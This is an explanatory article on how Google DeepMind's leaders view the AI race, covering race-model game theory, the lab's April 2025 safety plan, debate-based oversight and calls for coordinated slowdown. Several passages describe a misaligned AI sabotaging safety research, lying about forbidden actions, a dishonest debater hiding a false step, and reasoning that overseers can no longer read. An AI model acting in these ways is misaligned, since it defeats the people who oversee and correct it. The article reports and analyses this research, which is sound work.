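# Google DeepMind's leaders on the AI race and on using AI for alignment research

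## The people, the problem and what was said before 2025

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory and the developer of the Gemini models. Its leaders have put forward two ideas about the risks of advanced AI. The first is that as AI systems become better researchers, they should do more of the work of making later systems safe. The second concerns the pace of development. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the lab, has said he would prefer slower, internationally coordinated development because competition leaves too little time for safety. The two ideas are connected because safety research by AI systems still takes computing power and time, and a developer in a race is short of both.

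Hassabis and Shane Legg met in 2009 at University College London, according to TIME's 2023 profile of Legg, and founded DeepMind the next year with Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy, a video-game developer and a neuroscientist. He later won a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structures of proteins, and he led the lab until August 2026. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, its other AI lab, to form Google DeepMind. Fortune (2026) reports that the 2014 purchase alarmed Elon Musk enough that he started a competitor, OpenAI, with Sam Altman.

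Legg was DeepMind's chief scientist and became Chief AGI Scientist at the merger. He also led the team working on the safety of future, more powerful systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the lab's technical plan, and its thirty authors include Legg but not Hassabis. In public, Hassabis has talked a good deal about competition between developers, while Legg has mostly talked about when AGI will arrive and how to align it.

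Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. In the 2023 podcast interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Legg how he would recognise it. Legg said he would run a broad suite of tests, then invite people to look for ordinary mental tasks at which the machine still fell short. If they searched hard and found none, he would accept that it was AGI. Shah and colleagues plan for a more capable system, one that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

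Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. It gets harder as systems improve, since people struggle to judge work they could not have done themselves. AI-assisted alignment research is safety research in which AI systems do part of the work, such as running experiments or checking other AI systems. Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer to be less cautious because rivals may get ahead.

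### Why two careful labs might both cut safety

Suppose two labs each have 100 units of automated research labour to divide between safety and capability work. Each lab can choose a careful split, with 40 units on safety and 60 on capability, or a hasty one, with 10 on safety and 90 on capability. The lab that does more capability work finishes first, and if they do the same amount, each is equally likely to finish first. A careful winner has a 90% chance of building a safe system, and a hasty winner has a 60% chance. Winning safely is worth 100 to a lab, seeing its rival win safely is worth 20, and a disaster is worth 0 to both.

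The numbers are arbitrary, but they produce the problem. If both labs are careful, each can expect 90% of the average of 100 and 20, which is 54. The other outcomes are calculated the same way.

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | A gets 54, B gets 54 | A gets 12, B gets 60 |
| **Lab A is hasty** | A gets 60, B gets 12 | A gets 36, B gets 36 |

A does better by cutting safety whether B is careful (60 against 54) or hasty (36 against 12). B faces the same choice, so both cut and each ends up with 36, although both would prefer the 54 they would get if both were careful. Labs that care about disaster can still make this choice, knowing that together they have raised its chance from 10% to 40%.

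An enforceable agreement changes these numbers, but a promise to be careful does not. Suppose an outside body can check how each lab divides its labour and fine a lab that cuts safety. A fine worth more than 6 removes the gain from cheating when the rival complies. A fine above 24 makes care the better choice even for a lab that expects its rival to cheat. If inspectors catch only half of the violations, the fines have to double. The agreement also has to cover every lab that could win, because a third lab outside it could take the hasty split, finish first and leave each signatory with 12.

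AI-assisted alignment research offers a different way out. In the hopeful case, AI would make safety work four times as productive, so 10 units would achieve what 40 did before, and two hasty labs would get 54 each. This depends on AI helping safety work in particular, since faster capability work at both labs would only bring the end of the race closer. It also depends on neither lab then cutting the 10 units to 2.

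### The race model

At Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worked out a more general version of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Shah and colleagues cite the 2016 journal version when they warn that one developer's restraint may achieve little if a careless rival races ahead.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is ability minus safety, wins. Its system then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Since dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, a low μ represents a technology for which skipping precautions helps a team more than skill does.

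Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The two labs above, which put a rival's success at 20 out of 100, have an enmity of 0.8.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), and when μ is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, which means a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams choose one fifth, which means an 80% chance. If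 the enmity *e* between the two teams is halved, both choose complete safety and the risk disappears.

More teams therefore mean more danger. Armstrong and colleagues find the same when every team knows every other team's ability, but when each team knows only its own, adding teams can lower the danger. With *n* teams and enmity *e*, a team of ability *x* then chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take more risk than strong ones. Adding teams makes each weak team less careful, but it also makes a weak team less likely to win. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. At μ = 5, the same change lowers it from 3% to about 1.3%.

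Oddly, ignorance of the teams' abilities is always at least as safe as knowledge in this model. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any abilities, 33% if each knows its own, and 42% if both know both. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety, and cuts it more when the lead is smaller. When enmity and μ are both low, however, open knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

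This fits awkwardly with the remedies Armstrong and colleagues suggest: merging teams, building trust, sharing technology and agreeing to move away from the dangerous equilibrium. Agreements need inspection, and inspection produces the kind of knowledge that raises the risk where no agreement holds. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy gets in the way of trust, and so of agreements.

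The model is algebra with no data behind it, and its percentages are not forecasts. It treats safety as only a disadvantage, whereas a real developer may lose customers if its systems misbehave. But the teams in the model all judge the danger correctly and still skimp on safety, so better information about the risks of AI would not by itself end the race. A team that underestimated the danger would presumably skimp more.

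### What the founders said before 2025

Legg was already worried about an AI arms race in 2011, when he answered written questions for the blogging site LessWrong. He ranked AI as the century's top risk, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Asked how likely human extinction was within about a year of human-level AI if developers handled it badly, he replied maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He thought too few people took the risk seriously, but he also feared that once they did, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start to race. He doubted that researchers could make AGI safe in the abstract, before anyone understood how it would work. If he was right, much of the safety work has to wait until powerful systems are near, which is also when the pressure to race is greatest.

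Hassabis spoke publicly about coordination at a conference in Asilomar, California, in January 2017. According to the Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*, he wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers drop safety work because it adds nothing to capability. He suggested that the most capable developers agree on safety procedures, or perhaps agree to spend three years verifying their systems, and he expected this to be hard once governments were involved. Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, discusses the Asilomar race-avoidance principle, an unenforced commitment that AI teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety.

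In March 2022 Hassabis said on DeepMind's podcast that the company might have a responsibility to pause at some point. He thought it might be best, when AGI was close, to stop pushing performance and bring in the world's leading scientists and mathematicians to analyse the systems in detail. He left open whether DeepMind would do this if its rivals carried on.

A decision DeepMind made that year suggests how such a choice might go. It had found that developers were training many leading models inefficiently, and its Chinchilla paper explained how to get more capability from the same computing power. In a January 2023 TIME profile, Hassabis said an internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing would be unethical, since less scrupulous firms could use the result. DeepMind published, he said, partly because "we weren't the only people to know". That may well have been true, but this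 is also the reasoning behind the two-lab example, where a lab gains nothing by holding back alone. In the same profile Hassabis urged competitors to be more careful.

TIME cites a Wall Street Journal report that in 2021 Alphabet, Google's parent company, ended years of talks about a separate legal structure for DeepMind, meant to keep its AI out of any single company's control. Hassabis did not deny the attempts to set one up but played down concern about the existing arrangement.

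Both founders signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The one-sentence statement, quoted in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), calls for making "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By signing, the heads of competing labs publicly accepted the danger but did not commit to slowing down. Hassabis was more specific that October, saying that oversight could start with a body like the United Nations' climate science panel, as Milmo (2023) reported in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*. He also wanted a body modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*.

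Legg's statements from 2023 are more about whether alignment is achievable. He told TIME there was a 70% chance that he and others would solve the problem by 2028. He also gave even odds of AGI by that year. If the two were independent, the chance of AGI by 2028 with alignment unsolved would be 15%. They are surely not independent, and fast progress in AI could raise or lower that figure. Legg thought the problem might look obvious in hindsight.

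Patel asked Legg whether DeepMind had done more for safety or for capabilities, and Legg said he didn't know. He said that DeepMind had always had an AGI safety group and had lent the subject some credibility. Recruiting for safety work was hard at first. The first hire, in about 2013, would only take the job part-time because he feared that leaving capabilities work would hurt his career. Legg accepted that DeepMind had also accelerated capabilities, "maybe" by a bit, but thought that much of the progress would have come before long anyway, because several groups tend to have the same good ideas at once.

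The argument that others would have got there anyway is fair for any single discovery, though nobody can check whether they would have. It is a weaker defence of a whole company, because every lab in a race can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, they all go faster than any of them needed to.

Patel also asked whether developers should set capability thresholds at which they must have certain safeguards or slow down. Legg called this sensible but hard to make concrete. Among technical approaches, he saw promise in a DeepMind project in which AI systems debate an answer and people use the debate to judge the answer, an early form of using AI to help with oversight.

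Hassabis described something similar when Patel interviewed him in February 2024. He said that AI tools specialised for one domain could help human scientists to analyse what a more general system was doing, and that developers would need automated tests because such systems can behave in so many ways. If a model did something that its developers had told it not to do, and lied about it, he would "ideally pause" and find out why before continuing. The pause he described applied to one lab and one model, with no conditions on anyone else. He also said that the lab had to push scaling, the training of ever larger models, as hard as it could.

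## The April 2025 paper: how AI is meant to help with safety research

Google DeepMind published its technical plan on 2 April 2025. In it, Shah and colleagues concentrated on two dangers: people misusing AI, and AI systems knowingly acting against their developers' intentions. They thought it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030, so they favoured safety measures that a lab could quickly add to its existing training methods. Shah and Farquhar write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the paper is still the best guide to the safety team's overall vision, although the team has since turned more to aligning current Gemini models.

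### From assistance to delegation

Shah and colleagues start by assuming that AI abilities will not stop at the human level. In chess, AI has already gone far past it. The best program in 2024 had a rating of 3643, while the human record is 2882. With that gap, the program should take almost 99% of the points. They found no principled reason why more general systems should stop improving once they match people.

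People would then have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, at a speed and scale that no human team could follow. Shah and colleagues conclude that safety researchers have to use new AI abilities as they appear. At first, AI tools would help them, for example by coding experiments or creating datasets. Researchers would then delegate harder and harder tasks to the tools. Eventually, AI would have to do the "vast majority of the cognitive labor relevant to AI safety".

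The April 2025 paper calls the transition to delegating safety research to AI a period of elevated risk. Delegation makes research faster, so people have less time for important decisions, and those decisions concern work they did not do themselves. People therefore need ways to check AI-written safety research quickly.

Eventually each generation of AI would help to align the next, which Shah and colleagues call bootstrapping. Bootstrapping depends on the earlier generation being aligned, since an aligned system would try its best to align the next one. Safeguards might stop a misaligned system from causing a disaster, but they cannot make it do good research, and sabotage would be hard to spot in novel research. Errors could also build up from one generation to the next. If each generation independently had a 95% chance of passing on alignment intact, the chance that ten in a row would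 do so would be about 60%.

### How quickly AI research might speed up

Safety research may have to speed up because AI research might. Shah and colleagues think that recursive self-improvement could plausibly lead to runaway growth, and they use a standard economic model to show when it would. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, c, then:

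dA/dt = θ c^λ A^γ, where γ = λ − β + 1

The left side is how fast efficiency improves, and θ is a constant for research productivity. The exponent λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra research effort, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the research effort, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but harder ideas divide it by 2^β. Growth therefore accelerates without limit if r = λ/β, the "returns to research", is above 1. If r is below 1, progress continues but each doubling takes longer than the last.

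The best data come from computer chess, where Erdil and colleagues, in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), estimate r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 1.12, so the data do not rule out runaway growth even in chess. Erdil and colleagues also call this weak evidence that research effort drives chess progress at all, because they could not correct for other explanations, such as progress attracting effort. In computer vision, reinforcement learning and two other fields with poorer data, the median estimate of r is above 1, but the difference is not statistically significant. For software in general, *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a value of 1.25 from the same survey.

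The ratio r determines whether growth speeds up, and the gap between λ and β determines how sharply. The table applies the equation to four cases, assuming the first doubling after full automation takes one year.

| Case | λ | β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess estimate, with β set to 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 | about 12% longer | 18 years |
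| Break-even | 1 | 1 | 1 | the same | 10 years |
| Higher returns | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | about 13% shorter | 5.8 years |
| *GATE* default values | 0.4 | 0.32 | 1.25 | about 5% shorter | 7.9 years |

The last case has the highest r but accelerates more gently than the one above it, so r alone is a poor guide to how much time people would have. In the third case, the equation reaches infinite efficiency after 7.7 years. It would have to stop holding before then, but the model doesn't predict why or when.

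Shah and colleagues acknowledge two simplifications in their model. It leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes growth look too fast, and it holds the total stock of computing power fixed, which makes growth look too slow.

The first of these may be decisive. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that r above 1 is not enough for an intelligence explosion if research labour is a poor substitute for computing power. A lab's millions of AI researchers would then be waiting for computing power to run their experiments. Growth could run away only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, and in that case human researchers could have started it without AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds tasks that only people can do. In its model, AI's contribution to research capacity depends on whichever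 is slower, the growth of effective computing power or the fall in the share of tasks that still need a person.

Newer estimates of r are higher. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report central estimates by Ho and Whitfill of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as today within about 18 months of full automation. They describe the evidence on computing power as mixed. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works in the largest models, but better methods of extrapolation might fix that.

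Labs hold most of the data that could settle the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains how to use growth in software efficiency and in research effort to measure the returns to research. To measure effort, economists need to know how labs divide their spending among researchers, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Simple versions of this method can mislead. *Estimating Idea Production* finds that dividing one growth rate by the other probably overstates the returns in chess by a lot.

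The uncertainty about r does not weaken the case for the plan much, because Shah and colleagues claim only that runaway growth is plausible enough to prepare for, and the later estimates strengthen that claim. Whether the preparation would work matters more.

### Whether safety work would keep up

The plan relies on approximate continuity, the assumption that AI abilities rise smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, though not necessarily with time. This assumption lets a safety team prepare for the next few steps in ability instead of for arbitrarily powerful AI. It allows for some sudden gains, provided they are not too large, frequent or general.

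The evidence for the assumption is decent. In one study cited by Shah and colleagues, researchers predicted models' average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. Another study extrapolated broad test scores across a tenfold increase in computing power and was off by up to 20 points, which is a large error if the question is whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. On single tasks, Shah and colleagues found only a few cases of a model going from chance to above 90% in one step, and both of their examples involved increasing computing power roughly tenfold or more. They also note that the assumption doesn't cover the possibility that someone outside a lab could discover a cheap way to get much more out of a model already in public use.

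The argument is harder to sustain if AI systems take over AI research, because abilities could then leap within months. Shah and colleagues reply that research effort would have leapt too, so approximate continuity would still hold. They argue that if AI also helped with safety planning and monitoring, the leap would look closer to the trend relative to the labour spent preparing for it.

That is true only if enough of the new labour goes to safety. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, 20 of them on safety and the rest on capabilities, and AI adds the equivalent of another 900. If the lab divides the new labour in the same proportion, safety work and capability work both grow tenfold. If it gives safety only 5% of the new labour, safety work grows from 20 to 65 and capability work from 80 to 935. Safety work has then more than tripled, but there is about 72% less of it for each unit of capability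 work, so there is still a jump relative to safety effort.

Human checking could cause the same problem even in a lab that divides its labour well. If people have to do a fifth of the work on each safety project, and AI does the rest ten times as fast, the whole project goes only about 3.6 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast AI, it would go only five times as fast. Capability research has human bottlenecks too, but a faster program or a higher test score is often easier to verify than a claim that a model is honest.

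Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety and capability research at roughly similar rates for the foreseeable future, because the two share many tasks, such as coding experiments. They find the longer-term balance hard to predict. If AI helps capability research much more than safety research, they say, the field "may need greater investment" in applying AI to safety. They leave the details to future work because the details will depend on what future systems are good at.

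In their discussion of this problem, Shah and colleagues do not commit Google DeepMind to any share of labour or computing power for safety, or to a minimum below which capability work would have to wait. It is reasonable not to plan the research of a system that does not exist yet, but a lab can decide how to divide its resources without knowing what that system will be like. The same AI researchers could do either safety or capability work, and the race model suggests that a lab under pressure would choose capability work.

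### Using AI to judge AI

Faster safety research is of little use if people cannot tell whether it is right. Amplified oversight means using AI systems to help people judge AI outputs that they could not judge alone. Shah and colleagues aim for a human judge's feedback to be as good as if the judge understood all of the AI system's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect on it.

The DeepMind researchers see debate as the most promising approach. Two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge, each trying to expose flaws in the other's answer, and training rewards the copy that persuades the judge. Suppose an AI system drafts a contract several thousand pages long. A lawyer would need a very long time to check it all, but if a second copy of the system objects to one clause, the lawyer can read those few lines and decide whether the objection is sound.

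In theory, this lets a judge settle questions far beyond what the judge could work out alone. Suppose each claim in an argument rests on ten smaller claims, and the argument is six levels deep. The bottom level then has a million claims, and the debate follows one path down to one of them. The debaters cannot know in advance which path it will take, so an honest debater has the advantage if getting away with a lie is harder than exposing one.

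Shah and colleagues treat that condition as an open question, and the experiments they review had mixed results. In one reading-comprehension study, skilled human debaters helped judges reach the right answer, but GPT-4 debaters did not. A broader study found that debate did not significantly beat asking a weak AI judge the question directly, unless the debaters had information the judge lacked. A third study trained models to debate against themselves, which improved the judge's accuracy by about 4%. None of these set-ups closely resembles people judging a system that reasons better than they do.

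A dishonest debater can also cheat by breaking an easy question into many difficult smaller claims, where one is false and neither side knows which. The honest debater may be sure that the argument is wrong somewhere but cannot show the judge where. This problem, known as obfuscated arguments, appeared in early experiments as well as in theory.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules to deal with it. One debater, the prover, divides the argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover then has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If an argument has 100 steps, one of them false, and neither debater knows which, the estimator can give every step a probability of 99%. Together,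 these probabilities leave plenty of room for a mistake. The prover cannot show that any of them is too low because it doesn't know which step is false, so it cannot win by hiding the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. However, some true arguments also fail, because an estimator can defeat a long argument by slightly lowering the probabilities it assigns to many of the steps. A true argument therefore succeeds only if small changes in those probabilities would not overturn its conclusion. If a true claim has no such argument, the method rejects it. This is safer than accepting a false claim, but it might be a serious drawback for a lab in a hurry.

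The proof applies to debaters who play the game well, and training may not produce such debaters. The July 2026 version corrects an error that three of the authors found in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. That preprint was a short piece of safety research by human specialists, while under the plan people would have to verify far more research, written by AI. Shah and Farquhar say that most of the team's recent work on amplified oversight consists of experiments with debate, but the team has not published them.

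A simpler form of help has clearer results. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people recruited online checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of the people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

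Jain and colleagues then tested ten versions of AI help for people working on the difficult sentences. Search results and quoted evidence worked best, raising overall accuracy to 91.3%. When the assistant also showed its explanation, verdict and confidence, people relied on it too much, even when it was wrong. As people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the versions that steered them toward an answer began to make their performance worse.

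This is a difficulty for the plan, which depends on AI systems explaining themselves to people. Debate may suffer less, because the judge hears an objection as well as an explanation, but the study did not test that. The study also used questions that better human raters could answer correctly, whereas amplified oversight is ultimately meant for outputs for which nobody will have the right answers. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still described reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem and added that recent generations of AI systems had become harder to oversee.

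Shah and colleagues do not expect training to eliminate all misalignment, so their second line of defence uses monitoring and security restrictions to prevent severe harm even if a model is misaligned.

### How the plan differs from OpenAI's, and what it leaves out

OpenAI's 2022 plan focused on automating alignment research. Shah and colleagues agree that labs should automate this research when they can, but they see automation as a way to speed it up, not as the primary aim. Their methods are meant for overseeing any powerful model, though they say a lab could specialise them for an AI that does safety research.

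The difference is smaller than it sounds, since both plans end with AI doing most of the work, but it matters more at the start. A lab that aims first at an automated researcher has little to fall back on if that system arrives late or cannot be trusted, whereas Google DeepMind would still have its monitoring and security measures. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival lab Anthropic, found nothing very surprising in the approach. He wrote in *Import AI 407* that Google DeepMind was stacking up imperfect techniques in much the same way as the other leading labs.

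The paper does not cover governance, although Shah and colleagues warn about careless rivals and call technical work only half of the picture, with governance at least as important. They also leave out structural risks, which are harms that arise from how people, organisations and AI systems interact, with no single one at fault. Their examples include AI systems gradually taking over political and economic decisions, and surveillance that helps dictatorships last. Such problems often need new norms or institutions, which are hard for one developer to create. They note that not building AGI would avoid its harms but also give up its benefits.

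So the plan takes the race as given and sets out what a lab can do within it. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, the lab's announcement of the paper, which Legg co-signed, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) go a little further and call a coordinated international approach to governance "critical". They also describe an AGI Safety Council, led by Legg, that analyses risks and recommends safety measures within the company. They do not propose slower development or name the conditions under which Google DeepMind would accept it.

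## Calls for slower, coordinated development, February 2025 to July 2026

Hassabis has gone further than the lab's technical plan and said that the race itself should change. In February 2025, two months before the plan came out, he attended an international AI summit in Paris. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* reports that he thought AI would be harder to keep safe the more it became a race, and that rules would work only if most countries agreed to them. He had no specific proposal for getting that agreement, and the world's record on climate change did not make him hopeful. At the summit, the US and the UK refused to sign a statement on AI safety that critics had already faulted for lacking enforceable commitments.

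He made the same case in June at the SXSW festival in London. He argued that cooperation had to be international to be meaningful, because so many countries were building AI or hosting data centres, but that it looked "quite difficult in today's geopolitical context". The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’* reports that he also wanted "smart, adaptable regulation". He was asking for common rules but not yet for slower development.

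In January 2026, Demis Hassabis said that shortages of memory chips were slowing AI progress, as was the growing secrecy of companies that used to publish their research. "It may be a good thing that it's not as fast," he told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. He blamed the secrecy on commercial pressure, so in this one respect competition was slowing the field down.

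Later that month he shared a stage in Davos with Amodei, in a session whose transcript the World Economic Forum published. Hassabis still gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. He said a slightly slower pace than even he was predicting might be good, so that society could get things right, but that it would need some coordination. Amodei, who thought AGI could be one or two years away, said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, pointed out that Amodei could just slow down. He replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. He wanted the US to stop selling advanced chips to China instead. He said that would leave a competition between himself and Hassabis, which he was "very confident that we can work out".

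This would give the labs some time, but perhaps not much. If American labs were nine months ahead of Chinese ones, they could spend up to nine months on extra safety work before losing their lead, but only once. Amodei and Hassabis would also need the other American labs to join them. In an April conversation with his biographer Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis described his lab as only one of several actors, alongside five or six other leaders and the Chinese labs. Ahmed (2026), in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*, also quotes him as having a "gnawing feeling" that getting AGI safely over the line mattered much more than the commercial race.

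### The CERN model

Hassabis has favoured a CERN for AI since at least 2023. He described the idea in more detail at Davos in 2026, telling Emily Chang of Bloomberg that he had always hoped for scientific collaboration once AGI was close. He wanted the world's best minds to take the "final steps" together, with great rigour. Philosophers, social scientists and economists would work with the technologists to decide what people want from AGI and how everyone could benefit from it.

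At Stanford, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published in June, he described a much bigger version. With a magic wand, he said, he would have had researchers build general AI in something like CERN, criticising each other's ideas and checking that they understood each step. AGI would have arrived "maybe 10 years later". In the meantime, people would have benefited from specialised systems like AlphaFold, which researchers could have split off from the main project. But language models turned out to work surprisingly well, and chatbots made general AI a commercial product that companies could improve with engineering and money.

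The Stanford version expresses regret for a lost option, since nobody can now keep general AI out of the market. The Davos version is still possible, but companies would have to pool their work just when they had the most to gain by finishing alone. Someone would also have to decide when the final steps had begun, and Hassabis and Amodei, who each run a leading lab, still gave forecasts for AGI that were years apart.

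Hassabis does not say who would pay for the project or run it, who would own the finished system, or what would happen to Google's own work on Gemini. He also does not say how the project would deal with a government or company that stayed outside and kept developing AI. This was less of a problem for CERN, because companies were not losing money while its physicists looked for the Higgs boson. Beddoes told her guests that a CERN-like organisation was "a million years from where we are".

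The idea is appealing because a project without rivals could take as long as it needed. Hassabis said at Davos that the technical risks were a very tractable problem, given enough time and the best minds working together. He may be right, but the CERN model is a way to use that time well, and it cannot begin without an agreement to end the race.

### A pause if everyone else agrees

Chang had asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to stop. "I think so," he said, and went on to describe his CERN proposal. He then added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least to a set of minimum standards. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes this condition in full.

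In 2022 Hassabis had left open whether DeepMind would hold back near AGI if its rivals carried on. In his Davos answer he came close to saying it would not. He was less clear about what the rest of the world would have to agree to. In the same answer he mentioned both a worldwide halt to bigger models, which is a huge demand, and minimum standards for releasing them, which is a much more modest one.

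The journalist Robert Wright noted in his newsletter, reproduced on *New Savanna*, that AI safety advocates applauded the answer. He thought it was easy to say, since nobody expected all the other companies to agree any time soon. That is fair, but the statement has some value because a government that proposed a pause could quote it to Google.

Geoffrey Irving has worked on safety at OpenAI, at Google DeepMind and for the British government, and is one of the researchers behind the prover-estimator debate method. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the right time to slow down was now, or some time ago. He said fewer than ten people could bring about a slowdown if they agreed to it: the heads of the labs, the leaders of a couple of countries and potentially some people in China. A lab that slowed down alone might bring the others much closer to agreeing, he argued, because it would have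 made a stand. But he said lab heads do not want to hear this and "only want to do the non-unilateral things". He accepted that they had some argument for their position but called it a very convenient one.

The argument in the leaders' favor is that a lab that slows down alone may only lose its lead to a competitor. At Stanford, Hassabis called the situation a prisoners' dilemma. In the two-lab example, a lab that becomes careful alone loses the race, and the chance of disaster stays at 40%. The lead is also small enough to lose quickly. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes as almost equal to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

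The two-lab example assumes that the rival does not react, but Irving argues that rivals might. Nobody knows whether they would, but a leading lab could find out without giving up much by announcing a pause of a few weeks and inviting the others to match it. A longer pause would be much harder to take alone. Irving thinks that safer training methods might be two to ten times slower than usual, so a three-month training run could take from six months to two and a half years. He said that a race makes it hard for labs to use such methods, and that even a little pressure from governments could be enough to change that.

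In the same Davos conversation in which he asked for a slower pace, Hassabis said that Google DeepMind had been recovering the intensity of a start-up and was "getting used to shipping our models more and more quickly". Google still delays a release in some cases. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that it postponed its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro in July 2026 because the model was not yet good enough on some coding tests. That delay protected the product's reputation, but a delay for safety might have no such commercial benefit.

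### Legg on competition and pace

Legg has said less than Hassabis about how fast AI should develop. His fullest remarks are in *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, a December 2025 episode of Google DeepMind's podcast. He repeated his forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 and said he expected AI to far surpass human intelligence, partly because of the hardware. A brain uses about 20 watts and sends signals at about 30 metres a second, whereas a data centre can use 200 megawatts and send signals at the speed of light, both about ten million times higher.

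Legg said that if global competition meant nobody could stop the development of superintelligence, people would need to think very hard about how to make it "super ethical". He favours an approach he calls system two safety, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for slow, deliberate thinking. The AI system would reason step by step about the consequences of a difficult choice and the relevant moral norms, and people could read that reasoning. A system that got better at reasoning might then get better at ethics too. Legg said developers would have to check that the written reasoning reflected what the system was really trying to do.

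He said the lab might not release a model if tests showed it to be dangerous, and might withdraw one that failed too often in use. These precautions apply to individual models, and he did not propose that the industry slow down.

Legg came closest to calling for a slowdown in September 2026, when he told the *Financial Times* that AI capabilities were improving very fast and that the industry could not let them get ahead of safety measures. Amodei had just suggested slowing the release of frontier models without stopping research. Legg thought the idea was worth considering but wanted more discussion of how it would work, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese account of the interview, *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). He did not himself call for a slowdown in any of his statements from 2025 and 2026.

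Legg wants to use system two safety if competition cannot be stopped, but that method depends on readable reasoning, which competition could also undermine. That same month, his colleagues Shah and Dragan wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed a worrying decline in how much of its reasoning people could follow. They warned that competition could weaken companies' incentive to fix this, and they saw a role for regulation. They still thought the industry could go on building more capable models if it designed them to be transparent.

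### The essay of 14 July 2026

Hassabis had told his Stanford audience he would say more about regulation later in the year. In June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first limited GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners. Hassabis called the crackdown on Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. He had already spent months describing his own plan to the administration, rival labs and European officials.

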